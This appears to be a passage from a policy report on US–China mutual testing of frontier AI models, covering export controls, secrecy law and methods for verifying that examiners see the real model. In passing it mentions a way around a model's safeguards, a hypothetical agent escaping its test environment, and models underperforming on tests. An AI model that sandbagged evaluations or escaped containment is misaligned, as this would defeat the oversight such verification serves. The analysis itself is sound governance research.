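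Access that depends on a company's consent is not durable. The British case suggests that a government can have unusually deep access one year and none the next, without any change in the law. A Chinese company can't withdraw access like this as long as it wants to run a public chatbot.

Beijing could deepen its access with more testers and a new standard, while Washington would probably need an act of Congress to get access to models from companies that don't want to take part. The Chinese change looks easier in principle, and there are signs of interest in it. The newsletter AI Safety in China (2026) reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks.

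So far, though, the practical work has mostly covered the older subjects. Chen reports that the industry ministry's new benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will include attempts to bypass a model's safeguards through prompts, which would be new and useful. If testers got past Heron's safeguards that way, they might discover what it can do, but none of the six headings includes measuring its capabilities.

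### What informal influence adds in China

The table describes rules and known practice. Many people who follow China would object that a Chinese company will hand over whatever the Party asks for, so Beijing actually has total access to Heron from January onwards. If they are right, most of the comparison above is irrelevant.

The best-documented evidence is the case of Manus, a maker of AI agents. It developed its product in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to 荣, Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026, the state planning agency prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. The order and the company's statement, both public, show that Beijing can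 stop a sale even after a company has moved abroad. But the agency used a formal power to review foreign investment, and neither document suggests that officials examined Manus's models.

The commerce ministry's talks with leading developers in summer 2026 are closer to informal influence, though Reuters' report on them relied on anonymous sources. The talks covered unreleased models, so officials may have heard about some that no rule required companies to disclose. It is hard to say who influenced whom, because the draft export catalogue that followed in October left sales through apps and APIs untouched, as companies with foreign customers would have wanted.

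AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* summarises a May 2026 Bloomberg story that private-sector staff at DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies now need Chinese government approval for any foreign trip. The summary is second-hand, and the website has no particular standing. If the report is accurate, the state has a strong hold over the people who build models. An engineer who needs permission to attend a conference may be reluctant to refuse an official's questions, though answering them would still give the official less than access to the model itself.

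Some evidence points the other way. Qian reads the thousands of filing records as evidence of a free-for-all, contrary to the common picture of a state-backed sprint. This is weak evidence, because thousands of small companies could compete freely while officials closely watched the five or six that matter. The behaviour of those leading companies is stronger evidence. Alibaba kept the strongest version of its Qwen 3.6 series behind an API, but Webster thinks it did so for business reasons rather than on government orders. With Qwen 3.8, the company went back to publishing the weights of its strongest models. Beijing also let DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish theirs. Officials may have known exactly what those models could do and accepted the risk, or they may not have looked.

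Trivium China's reading of the summer meetings also fits poorly with the idea that Beijing has total access to Chinese models. Trivium thinks Beijing saw Washington working with developers to control dangerous models and wanted a similar function for itself. Beijing would have had less reason to want this if it could already see and direct everything.

American officials also have informal influence. For example, the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model. Comparing Chinese practice with American law would therefore be unfair. Informal influence is probably stronger in China, because companies there have fewer ways to resist in court or in the press. It is also harder to observe there, so a lack of published cases is weak evidence that nothing happened.

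Even so, the known cases are mostly about stopping something, such as a sale, a trip or perhaps foreign access. None shows officials obtaining a company's unpublished weights or a version of a model without safeguards. In Heron's case, a senior official in Beijing could probably prevent the June launch with a phone call, and might be able to keep the staff from using the model in March. But an official who wanted to do either because of the model's hacking skills would first have to learn about them, most likely from the company.

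## Whether either government may share its access with foreigners

The argument's second premise is that a government may share the access it obtains with foreigners. Suppose American officials have tested Heron, found that it can break into a power company's network, and want to warn Beijing. In both countries, secrecy rules restrict what officials can tell foreigners about a company's model, and export controls restrict what the company can show foreigners directly. These rules have exceptions, so whether a government may share its access depends largely on who can grant them.

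### What officials may repeat

The main American secrecy rule for company information is the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's trade secrets or confidential business information without legal authority. An employee who breaks it loses the job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Heron's weights would clearly be a trade secret. It is less clear whether the Act covers Heron's test score, but it also protects information about a company's processes and operations, and the San Francisco company could argue that a test of an unreleased model reveals both.

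Because the Act protects the company, the company can consent to disclosure. This is presumably how the US institute could publish o1's scores. Without consent, officials need authority from a statute or from a regulation that Congress empowered an agency to write, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). The Food and Drug Administration has such authority and can, on certain conditions, give foreign regulators confidential commercial information about a medicine, though it generally needs the owner's consent to pass on manufacturing secrets. AI testers seem to have no equivalent authority, so an official who wanted to send Beijing the details of Heron's attack would probably need the company's consent.

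The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could raise this problem quite soon. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital, American officials could probably tell Beijing that it had happened, but an explanation of how the agent escaped its test environment might contain trade secrets.

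The confidentiality conditions in Executive Order 14409 also apply. Any rule on whether officials can share results with other governments would be in the framework, which is unpublished. The executive branch can release its own secrets, such as the order's classified benchmark, to another government on its own authority, but it would still be bound by the Trade Secrets Act.

Chinese officials have similar duties. The Interim Measures require everyone involved in a security assessment or inspection to keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology, so officials could classify what they knew about Heron. But the law lets agencies give state secrets to foreigners under separate state rules. The provincial official who tested the chatbot could therefore discuss it with an American only if the leadership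 authorised the conversation.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law applies to companies as well. It forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which would include model weights. A testing institute is not obviously a law-enforcement body, so the Hangzhou company could argue that it was free to answer the US institute's questions, but doing so without first asking the authorities would be risky. The article also requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under China's treaties or on the principle of equality and reciprocity, which leaves room for an agreement.

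On paper, the Chinese government is freer than the American government to share what it knows, though that doesn't mean it would want to. It can approve nearly everything itself, while the American government may also need the developer's consent.

### The letter to Anthropic

The Trade Secrets Act does not stop a developer from showing foreigners its own model, but export controls can. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model, and that it counted giving someone access as an export. The requirement covered all foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

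Anthropic could not quickly identify its foreign users, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that the government was recalling a product already available to hundreds of millions of people.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. The department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Those letters usually name particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter unprecedented in breadth and notes that the government did not publish it.

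The letter cited two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

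The government acted after another company, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The government helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but those tests did not lead it to stop the release. It acted only after a tip from a company, and then had to use a rule about foreigners to get the model withdrawn at home.

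The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but it exempted no one for Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The episode had lasted 18 days. On 6 July, a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government listed the revocation among its main items.

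### When a test counts as an export

Rozenshtein finds the legal authority for the order plausible, but the doubts about it are serious. They also help show which kinds of foreign testing American export law might cover.

The case that export law applies is strongest for the weights, because they are technology and sending a copy to Beijing would be an export in the ordinary sense. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. Letting a Chinese examiner inspect Heron's weights on the company's computers in San Francisco would therefore raise the same licensing question as letting the examiner take a copy home. Keeping the examination on the owner's machines makes theft harder but does not avoid export law.

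It is less clear whether weights are controlled now. A Biden administration rule put some on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it. Since the Anthropic order ended, no published rule seems to have replaced it. Commerce could send another letter at any time.

The case for controlling black-box access is much weaker. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks Commerce doesn't yet have this power, though the letter to Anthropic was written on the assumption that it does.

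A grey-box test could also be an export because of what the model outputs. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another controlled item. If Heron, with its safeguards removed, wrote working attack code for a foreign examiner, that code might count as technology even if access to the model did not. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers some outputs of this kind. But the letter to Anthropic did not specify which controlled items the company's models were needed for.

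The rules may also not reach every foreigner. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military intelligence rule, which concerns specific countries, to require licences for every foreigner. The lack of precedent helps a Canadian much more than a Chinese government examiner, who is close to the kind of person the rule is meant for.

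### Announcement No. 48

Four months later China proposed its own export controls on AI models. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a plan to add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to the text on the commerce ministry's website, 23 of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The others are in biomedicine and solar power.

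The draft sets three thresholds for restricting a large model. Two are fixed numbers of parameters and training operations, which ordinary models may one day pass. The third is a place among the world's ten most capable models, which will keep applying to China's strongest models as long as they stay near the frontier. Chinese law also counts the transfer of technical secrets and some technical services as technology exports, so an engineer who taught foreign examiners how the company had trained Heron might need a licence even if the weights stayed in Hangzhou.

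The draft exempts models with public weights and technology published in academic papers, so it would mainly restrict what foreigners cannot already get.

The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December, so apparently no company needs a licence under the new entries yet. But the registration duty already applies, even to exports that were under way when it began. The ministry can extend the duty to other situations by notice, so it could add foreign testing without waiting for the new catalogue. In answers published by CCTV News, the ministry's spokesperson said that registration was meant to show officials the demand for such exports and guard against risks, and cited Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as the legal basis.

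The spokesperson also explained in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) (roughly, "Commerce ministry explains the revision of the export catalogue") that foreigners' use of a restricted model through an API or app would not count as an export, because the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. China has thus publicly distinguished remote use from transfer in advance, a distinction the US Commerce Department ignored in its letter to Anthropic.

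A foreign government could therefore query Heron in Hangzhou without an export licence, if Heron were classified only as restricted technology. But the draft would ban some AI exports altogether, including technology for generating and mutating malicious code. It would only restrict technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Heron can do both, and it is unclear how officials would classify a general model when one of its capabilities is banned from export. The exemption for API access mentions restricted models but not prohibited technology.

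The table compares how the rules in the two countries would treat different kinds of foreign examination.

| What the foreign examiner gets | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the ordinary model over the internet | Traditionally not an export, but Commerce treated it as one in June 2026 | Not an export, according to the ministry |
| Attack code from a version without safeguards | Possibly an export of technology | Unclear; the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code |
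| A look at the weights on the owner's machines | An export to the examiner's country, if Commerce controls the weights | Unclear, since nothing may leave China |
| A copy of the weights to take home | An export, needing a licence if Commerce controls the weights | An export; the draft would require a licence for the strongest models |
| The host government's test results | Officials may need the developer's consent, and must clear anything classified | Officials need approval from above |

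In both countries, the more dangerous a model's capabilities, the harder it is to show the model to foreigners. Commerce acted against Fable because it might help hackers, and the Chinese ministry cited attacks on critical infrastructure as a reason for its controls. These are sensible reasons for stopping exports, but they apply most strongly to the models that a rival has the most reason to want examined.

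### Britain's seventeen days

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best test case for how Washington treats foreign examiners in practice. It has no legal power to obtain models and depends on the developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). For a long time that goodwill was enough. The institute worked with its American counterpart to find security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and it helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June launch.

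On 24 September 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until US agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

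The request helps to explain why the companies held back their models that month. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, saying that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access. Kelly connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. The institute could presumably test those models once they were on sale, but it had lost the chance to find problems before the public did.

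Britain responded mostly in private. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied the administration, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision (Butcher 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The British institute could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but it must have been longer for Mythos 5.1.

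Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while the September reports describe a request. The difference matters legally because nobody has cited a rule that Anthropic would have broken by sending Mythos 5.1 to London. But the company had lost two models to an export control letter three months earlier, so it had good reason to take a request seriously.

The wider disagreement over AI remained after the quarrel. The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan was due to give a speech arguing that the leading developers could not be left to regulate themselves, while Trump has argued that they largely should be. The Straits Times took the reversal as a sign that the American attitude to international work on AI safety had softened. That may be right, but the administration could also have finished its own tests or decided that the dispute was not worth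 continuing.

### From an ally to a rival

The American government hesitated to show its models to Britain, which suggests it may never show them to China. The official's stated reason supports this. If a new model can find flaws in American power stations, Washington wants to fix them before anyone else learns about them. Britain is unlikely to exploit such flaws but China might, so Washington would have more reason to make Chinese examiners wait.

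The wait might leave Chinese examiners very little time. Even if Washington let them see Heron on the same day as the banks, they would have three weeks before the public launch. If Washington first gave the utilities a month to repair their systems, the examiners would get access after the launch. They could still learn something useful, but too late to warn anyone before the model came out.

The comparison with Britain is imperfect, because Britain had few models of its own to show in return for seeing American ones, whereas China has many. Governments sometimes give a rival access that no ally receives, because the rival has something to trade. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, the United States let Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of a missile plant in Utah, and American inspectors did the same at a plant in the Soviet Union. Reluctance to give Britain access is therefore only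 moderate evidence about a bargain with China.

The episode is better evidence of how reliable an American promise would be. One White House office interrupted an arrangement that had worked for years, apparently without citing any law, and the administration reversed itself within weeks. If the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue with China, promised Chinese examiners a visit in March, the Office of the National Cyber Director could ask the company in February to postpone it. Britain had a minister who could telephone Washington and a long record of helping American companies find flaws, and China would have neither.

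No foreign institute is known to have regularly tested unreleased Chinese models with the developers' help, so there is no comparable Chinese case. Beijing may forbid such testing, or foreigners may not have asked for it because so many Chinese models' weights are public. The absence of a case is therefore weak evidence of whether Beijing would allow one.

The British case also shows that the second premise is badly worded for the American system. The companies gave the British institute access directly. Washington objected and later stopped objecting, but it did not share its own copy of a model or its own test results. An American offer to China would probably work the same way, with a developer providing access to its model and the government permitting it. That would avoid most of the Trade Secrets Act problems, because a company can reveal its own secrets. The second premise should therefore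 be that the government can permit access, though the developer would also have to agree.

### Permission as something to trade

Export controls obstruct this kind of cooperation, but they also give a government something to offer. If any developer could show its model to any foreigner, a government's consent would be worth nothing in a negotiation.

Commerce has already given narrowly limited consent. Its letter of 26 June allowed certain partners and their foreign staff to use one model but not the other. A similar letter could allow named Chinese examiners to test one model at one site for ten days. The administration also continued to choose who gets a model after the Anthropic order ended. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described it as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios describes frontier models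 as new instruments of American influence.

China's draft uses permission in the same way, but more openly. Joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards would get automatic licences, granted almost on application. The draft would also ease exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has promoted, when they need technology for capacity building, sharing or rule-making, according to Xinhua. China is thus already offering better access to countries that join. The ministry says the controls are not aimed at any particular country and that China wants dialogue on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control. It could write an exception for foreign testing in much the same terms.

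Commerce could license Anthropic to admit Chinese examiners, but the licence would not oblige the company to do so, and Anthropic might refuse for commercial or security reasons. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse if the ministry had approved the visit as part of a deal with Washington.

Congress could also bar the US institute from cooperating bilaterally with China without special approval, as it has done to NASA and the White House science office through spending laws since 2011. A president might then be able to license a visit but not to pay American testers to take part in it.

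Permission is also easy to withdraw. Commerce imposed a worldwide control in one afternoon and removed it 18 days later, both by letter, and a rival would reasonably fear that a licence could disappear as quickly. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control with technical criteria, so that every developer would know which models it covered. Commerce could also publish an exception for foreign examiners. The administration could still revoke that exception, but only publicly, so the other government would know at once.

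## What each government could credibly offer

Suppose Washington and Beijing each decide to show the other something about Heron before its public launch. A government could send a written summary of what its own testers found. It could let foreign examiners question the model at a supervised terminal, or test a version without safeguards. Or it could let them examine the weights in a secured room with no outside connections.

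With each successive offer, the rival learns more and the owner takes on more risk. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list seven dangers of letting outsiders test a closed model, including theft, tampering, and access that persists after the evaluation ends. They had private evaluators in mind, but a rival government would have more skill and stronger motives.

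A government that received such an offer would want to know whether the other side has the access now, could compel the developer to provide it, and is allowed to share it. The receiving government would also want to know whether its own examiners could believe what they saw. For a closed model like Heron, the answers are roughly as follows.

| Offer | Government | Has the access now? | Could compel it? | May share it? | Would the rival believe it? |
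|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of test results | China | Yes, but mainly on content | Yes | With approval from above | Probably if it is a warning, hardly if it is reassuring |
| Summary of test results | United States | Yes, for models that developers submit | No | May need the developer's consent; classified parts need clearance | Probably if it is a warning, hardly if it is reassuring |
| Supervised questioning | China | Yes, through test accounts | Yes, for public services | Yes; the commerce ministry does not count remote use as an export | Only about the version on show |
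| Supervised questioning | United States | Yes, by agreement | No | The developer can allow it unless Commerce objects | Only about the version on show |
| Test without safeguards | China | No known case | Probably | Unclear, but Beijing could make an exception | Yes if the model proves dangerous, much less if it seems harmless |
| Test without safeguards | United States | Often | No | Possibly only with an export licence | Yes if the model proves dangerous, much less if it seems harmless |
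| Weights in a secured room | China | No known case | Probably | Unclear, but Beijing could authorise it | Yes about those weights, but not that the company uses them |
| Weights in a secured room | United States | Unclear; classified tests may involve a copy | No | Only with a licence, if Commerce controls the weights | Yes about those weights, but not that the company uses them |

### Where access and offers come apart

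China has tested hundreds of chatbots, but mainly for content, so a summary of its results would not help Washington protect a power station. It is also unclear who in Beijing would write a more useful one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names eight Chinese state bodies with a stake in the matter, and finds that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". The industry ministry's academy or the Shanghai laboratory could run the tests, but neither could speak for the state.

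American officials have the test results that Beijing would want, but they have become more reluctant to release them. In June the administration reportedly told the US institute to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). A confidential summary for Beijing would not be a publication, but if it leaked, the administration would have to explain why it gave Beijing results that it withholds from Americans. Beijing can already learn a little from the British institute, which tested Anthropic's Mythos in April and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses (Reuters, 2026, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*).

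A government's own account of its companies' models is weak evidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that countries could exchange self-reported results almost immediately, but that these provide "very little confidence" on their own. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Reports of danger are more credible than reports of safety, however. If Beijing wrote that Heron can shut down substations, Washington would probably believe it, since a government seldom gains by inventing a danger in its own company's product. Washington could not rely on a report that Heron was harmless, because Beijing would want it to think so whether or not it was true.

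Supervised questioning is the most realistic offer that involves the model itself. Both governments already have this access, and developers sell something similar to customers. The host could limit the number of questions, which would ease worries about distillation. An official could also watch for attempted misuse.

Whether a government could offer a test of the version without safeguards is harder to predict from the access it has today. Chinese officials are not known to have obtained such a version, but Beijing could probably offer the test anyway, because the CAC can hold back a chatbot until the company cooperates, and the leadership could make an exception to the draft export ban on technology for generating malicious code. The US institute often receives versions with reduced safeguards, but developers supply them to help their own government, and none is known to have agreed to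 let Chinese officials use them. The United States might therefore have to offer less access than it has.

A Chinese offer to let American testers examine a model with public weights would be worth little, since they can already do so without asking. Beijing would be giving something away only if it offered access to closed models, such as the full version of MiniMax's M4, and it would be most reluctant to show those.

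Neither government could credibly offer the weights of a closed model today. Chinese officials might obtain them through their inspection powers or informal pressure. A later US president could try to use the Defense Production Act, but Biden used it only to request documents, and using a law on industrial supplies to admit a rival's examiners would be a great stretch. The owner would also worry about theft, because Heron's weights take up 2.5 terabytes at one byte per parameter and fit on a drive smaller than a paperback.

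### Is the model in the room the model in use?

A government that can command its developers can make an offer more easily, but its rival has more reason to doubt what it is shown. If Beijing can order the Hangzhou company to show Heron to American examiners, it can also order the company to show them a weaker model under the same name. An American company could make the same switch, but it would depend on the silence of employees who can resign and talk to a newspaper.

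The possibility of a swap makes a clean result less informative. In the earlier example, a week's test that would miss a dangerous skill in one model out of five found nothing, and the officials' estimate fell from 10 percent to about 2 percent. That assumed the company had supplied the real model. Suppose instead that a host with a dangerous model would swap it for a harmless one half the time. The examiners would then find nothing in 60 percent of cases where the real model was dangerous: the half with a swap, plus a fifth of the other half. After a clean test, their estimate would be

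(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percent. If the host would always swap a dangerous model, the estimate would stay at 10 percent and the examiners would have wasted their week. A test that does find the skill remains convincing, because it is much harder to fake an ability than to hide one.

**Comparing answers.** The simplest check is to wait for the public launch and ask the chatbot the same questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest this but note that developers often change a model between outside testing and release, so different answers do not prove deceit. The answers could also match even if the provider is dishonest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which examines companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model, describes how such a provider could recognise test questions and treat them differently, or mix answers from two models.

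Statistical tests work much better when the examiner has a trusted copy of the model. The method in *DiFR* (2025) compares each token (a word or part of a word) that a service produces with what the trusted copy would have produced from the same random seed. It detects a heavily compressed version of a model almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or about two paragraphs. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also assumes a trusted copy and focuses on models with public weights. Washington could use such tests to check whether a Chinese chatbot runs the weights its maker published. They would not help with Heron, because Washington has no copy of it.

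Some methods instead record a fingerprint of the model's internal activity. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a cheater could write any text and then compute a matching fingerprint.

**Secure hardware.** With a closed model, examiners need a way to recognise the weights without holding them. They could use a hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters even one weight. The check would work as follows:

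1. The company loads Heron into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner is not supposed to be able to look into.
2. The hardware computes the hash of Heron's weights and code, and signs it with a private key.
3. The examiners run their tests and keep the signed hash.
4. After the launch, the machines that serve the public sign the hash of whatever they are running, and the examiners compare the two.

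Scher and Thiergart considered this mostly solved in principle and expected it to be ready in one to four years. *Attestable Audits* (2025) adds a public registry of results, so users can also confirm that they are using the model that passed the audit.

A foreign government institute has now taken part in a double-blind test of a closed model. In August 2026, Google announced that Singapore's AI safety institute was among the evaluators of one of its smaller Gemini models in a sealed environment. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see their questions. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the British institute used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, a nonprofit,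 wrote the software for both. NIST has also arranged to use OpenMined's software for confidential evaluations.

Hiding the questions would help with tests of hacking, because American examiners would not have to show Beijing what they know about breaking into power stations. But the Singapore test ran on Google's own cloud, and Singapore had little reason to fear that Google would attack its own hardware. A hostile state that owns the building and the machines might attack them. Scher and Thiergart doubted that 2024 chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and Nvidia did not design its secure mode to resist advanced physical attacks. The examiners also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which would probably be Nvidia for Chinese examiners in San Francisco and might be a Chinese company for American examiners in Hangzhou.

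**Mathematical proof.** A cryptographic method could remove the need to trust the chip. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes one in which the company first publishes a commitment to an exact model. The commitment hides the weights and prevents the company from changing them. For each answer, the company can then prove that the committed model wrote it, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

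To keep the cost down, the proof covers only a random sample of the computation. If a fraction *σ* of the computation is false, the chance that *k* samples catch it is

1 − (1 − *σ*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If a provider falsified half the computation, ten samples would catch the fraud 99.9 percent of the time. Song's default setting uses many more samples because a cheating provider could retry until a false proof passed. But that setting is guaranteed to catch only providers that falsify at least half the computation, and a stricter one requires more computation. Producing a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about seven and a half minutes on a graphics processor, and Heron is about 4,000 times larger.

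*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends sampled proofs to models with 70 billion parameters, a thirty-sixth of Heron's size. Its receipts identify the main weights, but a registry would also have to record the other settings that affect an answer. These proofs are improving quickly but are not ready for a model like Heron.

### What the proof would leave out

Even a perfect proof would show only that the company used Heron for the answers it covered, not that the company has no better model elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checks on declared uses of AI chips from the search for undeclared ones. It proposes six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

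Baker and colleagues think the layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, while states could probably get around the technical layers until research advances. Whistleblowing would work much less well in China, where an engineer who told a foreign examiner about a hidden model might go to prison, than in the United States, where an engineer who reported one might lose a job. Interviews would have much the same problem, especially if an official sat in the room.

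Researchers disagree somewhat about how soon verification could work. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years with serious effort. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cautions that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may arise before technical ones, and does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) treats oversight, mathematical proofs and infrastructure monitoring as complementary approaches, and says that the available methods vary in maturity. Both Chinese and Western researchers wrote the paper, which matters because neither government is likely to trust a tool that only the other side has inspected.

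Even after the examiners confirmed that the model was Heron, its test results could mislead them. A developer could train it to underperform in tests, or the model might do so without instructions. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to rule this out for sufficiently advanced systems. A reassuring result would therefore be weaker evidence than an alarming one.

### Would the visit take place?

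Chinese officials might doubt that a visit to an American company would happen more than they would doubt what the company showed them. The company could withdraw its consent, or a new president could revoke Executive Order 14409, as Trump revoked Biden's order. An office with no part in the talks could also object, as one did when it interrupted British testing.

Suppose a visit requires a developer's consent, an export licence and no objection from any other office, and each condition has an 80 percent chance of holding until the examiners arrive. If the risks are independent, the visit has about a 51 percent chance of taking place (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The Chinese government could also change its mind, but the Hangzhou company could hardly cancel the visit on its own.

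A government that relies on developers' consent can still run a substantial testing programme. The British institute assessed 30 models this way between 2023 and 2025, Hurel and colleagues report. But a Chinese visit would probably help the companies less than British testing did and might frighten customers, so a developer would need a stronger reason to keep its promise.

Washington could make its offer firmer by having the developer sign it too, with fixed dates and a penalty for withdrawal. This would tie the developer's hands, in Fearon's sense, and Beijing would know that the company had agreed. The White House could still object on security grounds. For now, a Chinese offer looks more likely than an American one to go ahead, but less likely to involve the real model.

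### Chemical plants: the promise came before the power

The United States has promised foreign inspectors access that it could not yet provide. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified on 25 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit private plants that make or use certain chemicals. Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) to put the convention into effect eighteen months later. In July 1999 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration was still proposing detailed rules for inspections in its *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999). Private plants did not open to inspectors until after that.

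This contradicts the premise that a government cannot offer more access than it has at home, at least if that means the access it has on the day it makes the promise. As with Carter's promise on oil prices, the international commitment came before the domestic power to carry it out. A rival should therefore ask whether a government could create that power in time, which depends on Congress as much as on the current rules for testing.

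The law also limits what inspectors can do. If a plant's owner refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, which one member can request because it suspects another of cheating, officials need a criminal search warrant under *22 USC 6725*. The owner decides whether its own staff or the inspectors take a sample, and the law forbids sending any sample to a laboratory abroad. Under another section of the U.S. Code, the president may refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security.

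The president's right to refuse an inspection weakens the promise where a rival would most want to rely on it. The Convention itself gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. In an AI agreement, a similar clause would let a president keep examiners away from almost any model that can break into a power company's computers, so they might get to examine only harmless models.

The 1998 law also bars the government from making companies waive their constitutional rights in return for contracts or other benefits. Developers stay in the voluntary AI schemes partly because they hope for government business, so an AI law with the same protection would give officials a formal power but reduce their informal influence.

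The ban on sending samples abroad resembles the secured room. Inspectors can have a sample analysed inside the United States and take home the result, but not the sample. Examiners could likewise bring their tests to Heron and leave with a score. But Heron's weights are the whole product, while a chemical sample is only a small part of what a plant makes, and anyone who copied the weights could run the model without its developer.

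Chemists can also measure a banned substance far more reliably than AI testers can measure how dangerous a model is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) illustrates the contrast with two Soviet missiles. The 1987 missile treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation because their warheads differed. Inspectors have no instrument that can detect from outside whether a model contains the knowledge needed to attack a substation, and if a test finds no such knowledge, the examiners may only have asked the wrong questions.

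The chemical case was also politically easier because the American chemical industry supported the Convention. The leading AI companies have made no comparable commitment to admit Chinese examiners. A plant may make much the same chemicals for a decade, so inspections were still useful after a delay of two or three years. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in that time, so an AI law would have to cover future models, or inspectors would arrive to examine a model the company no longer used.

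### Nuclear safeguards: the state keeps the accounts

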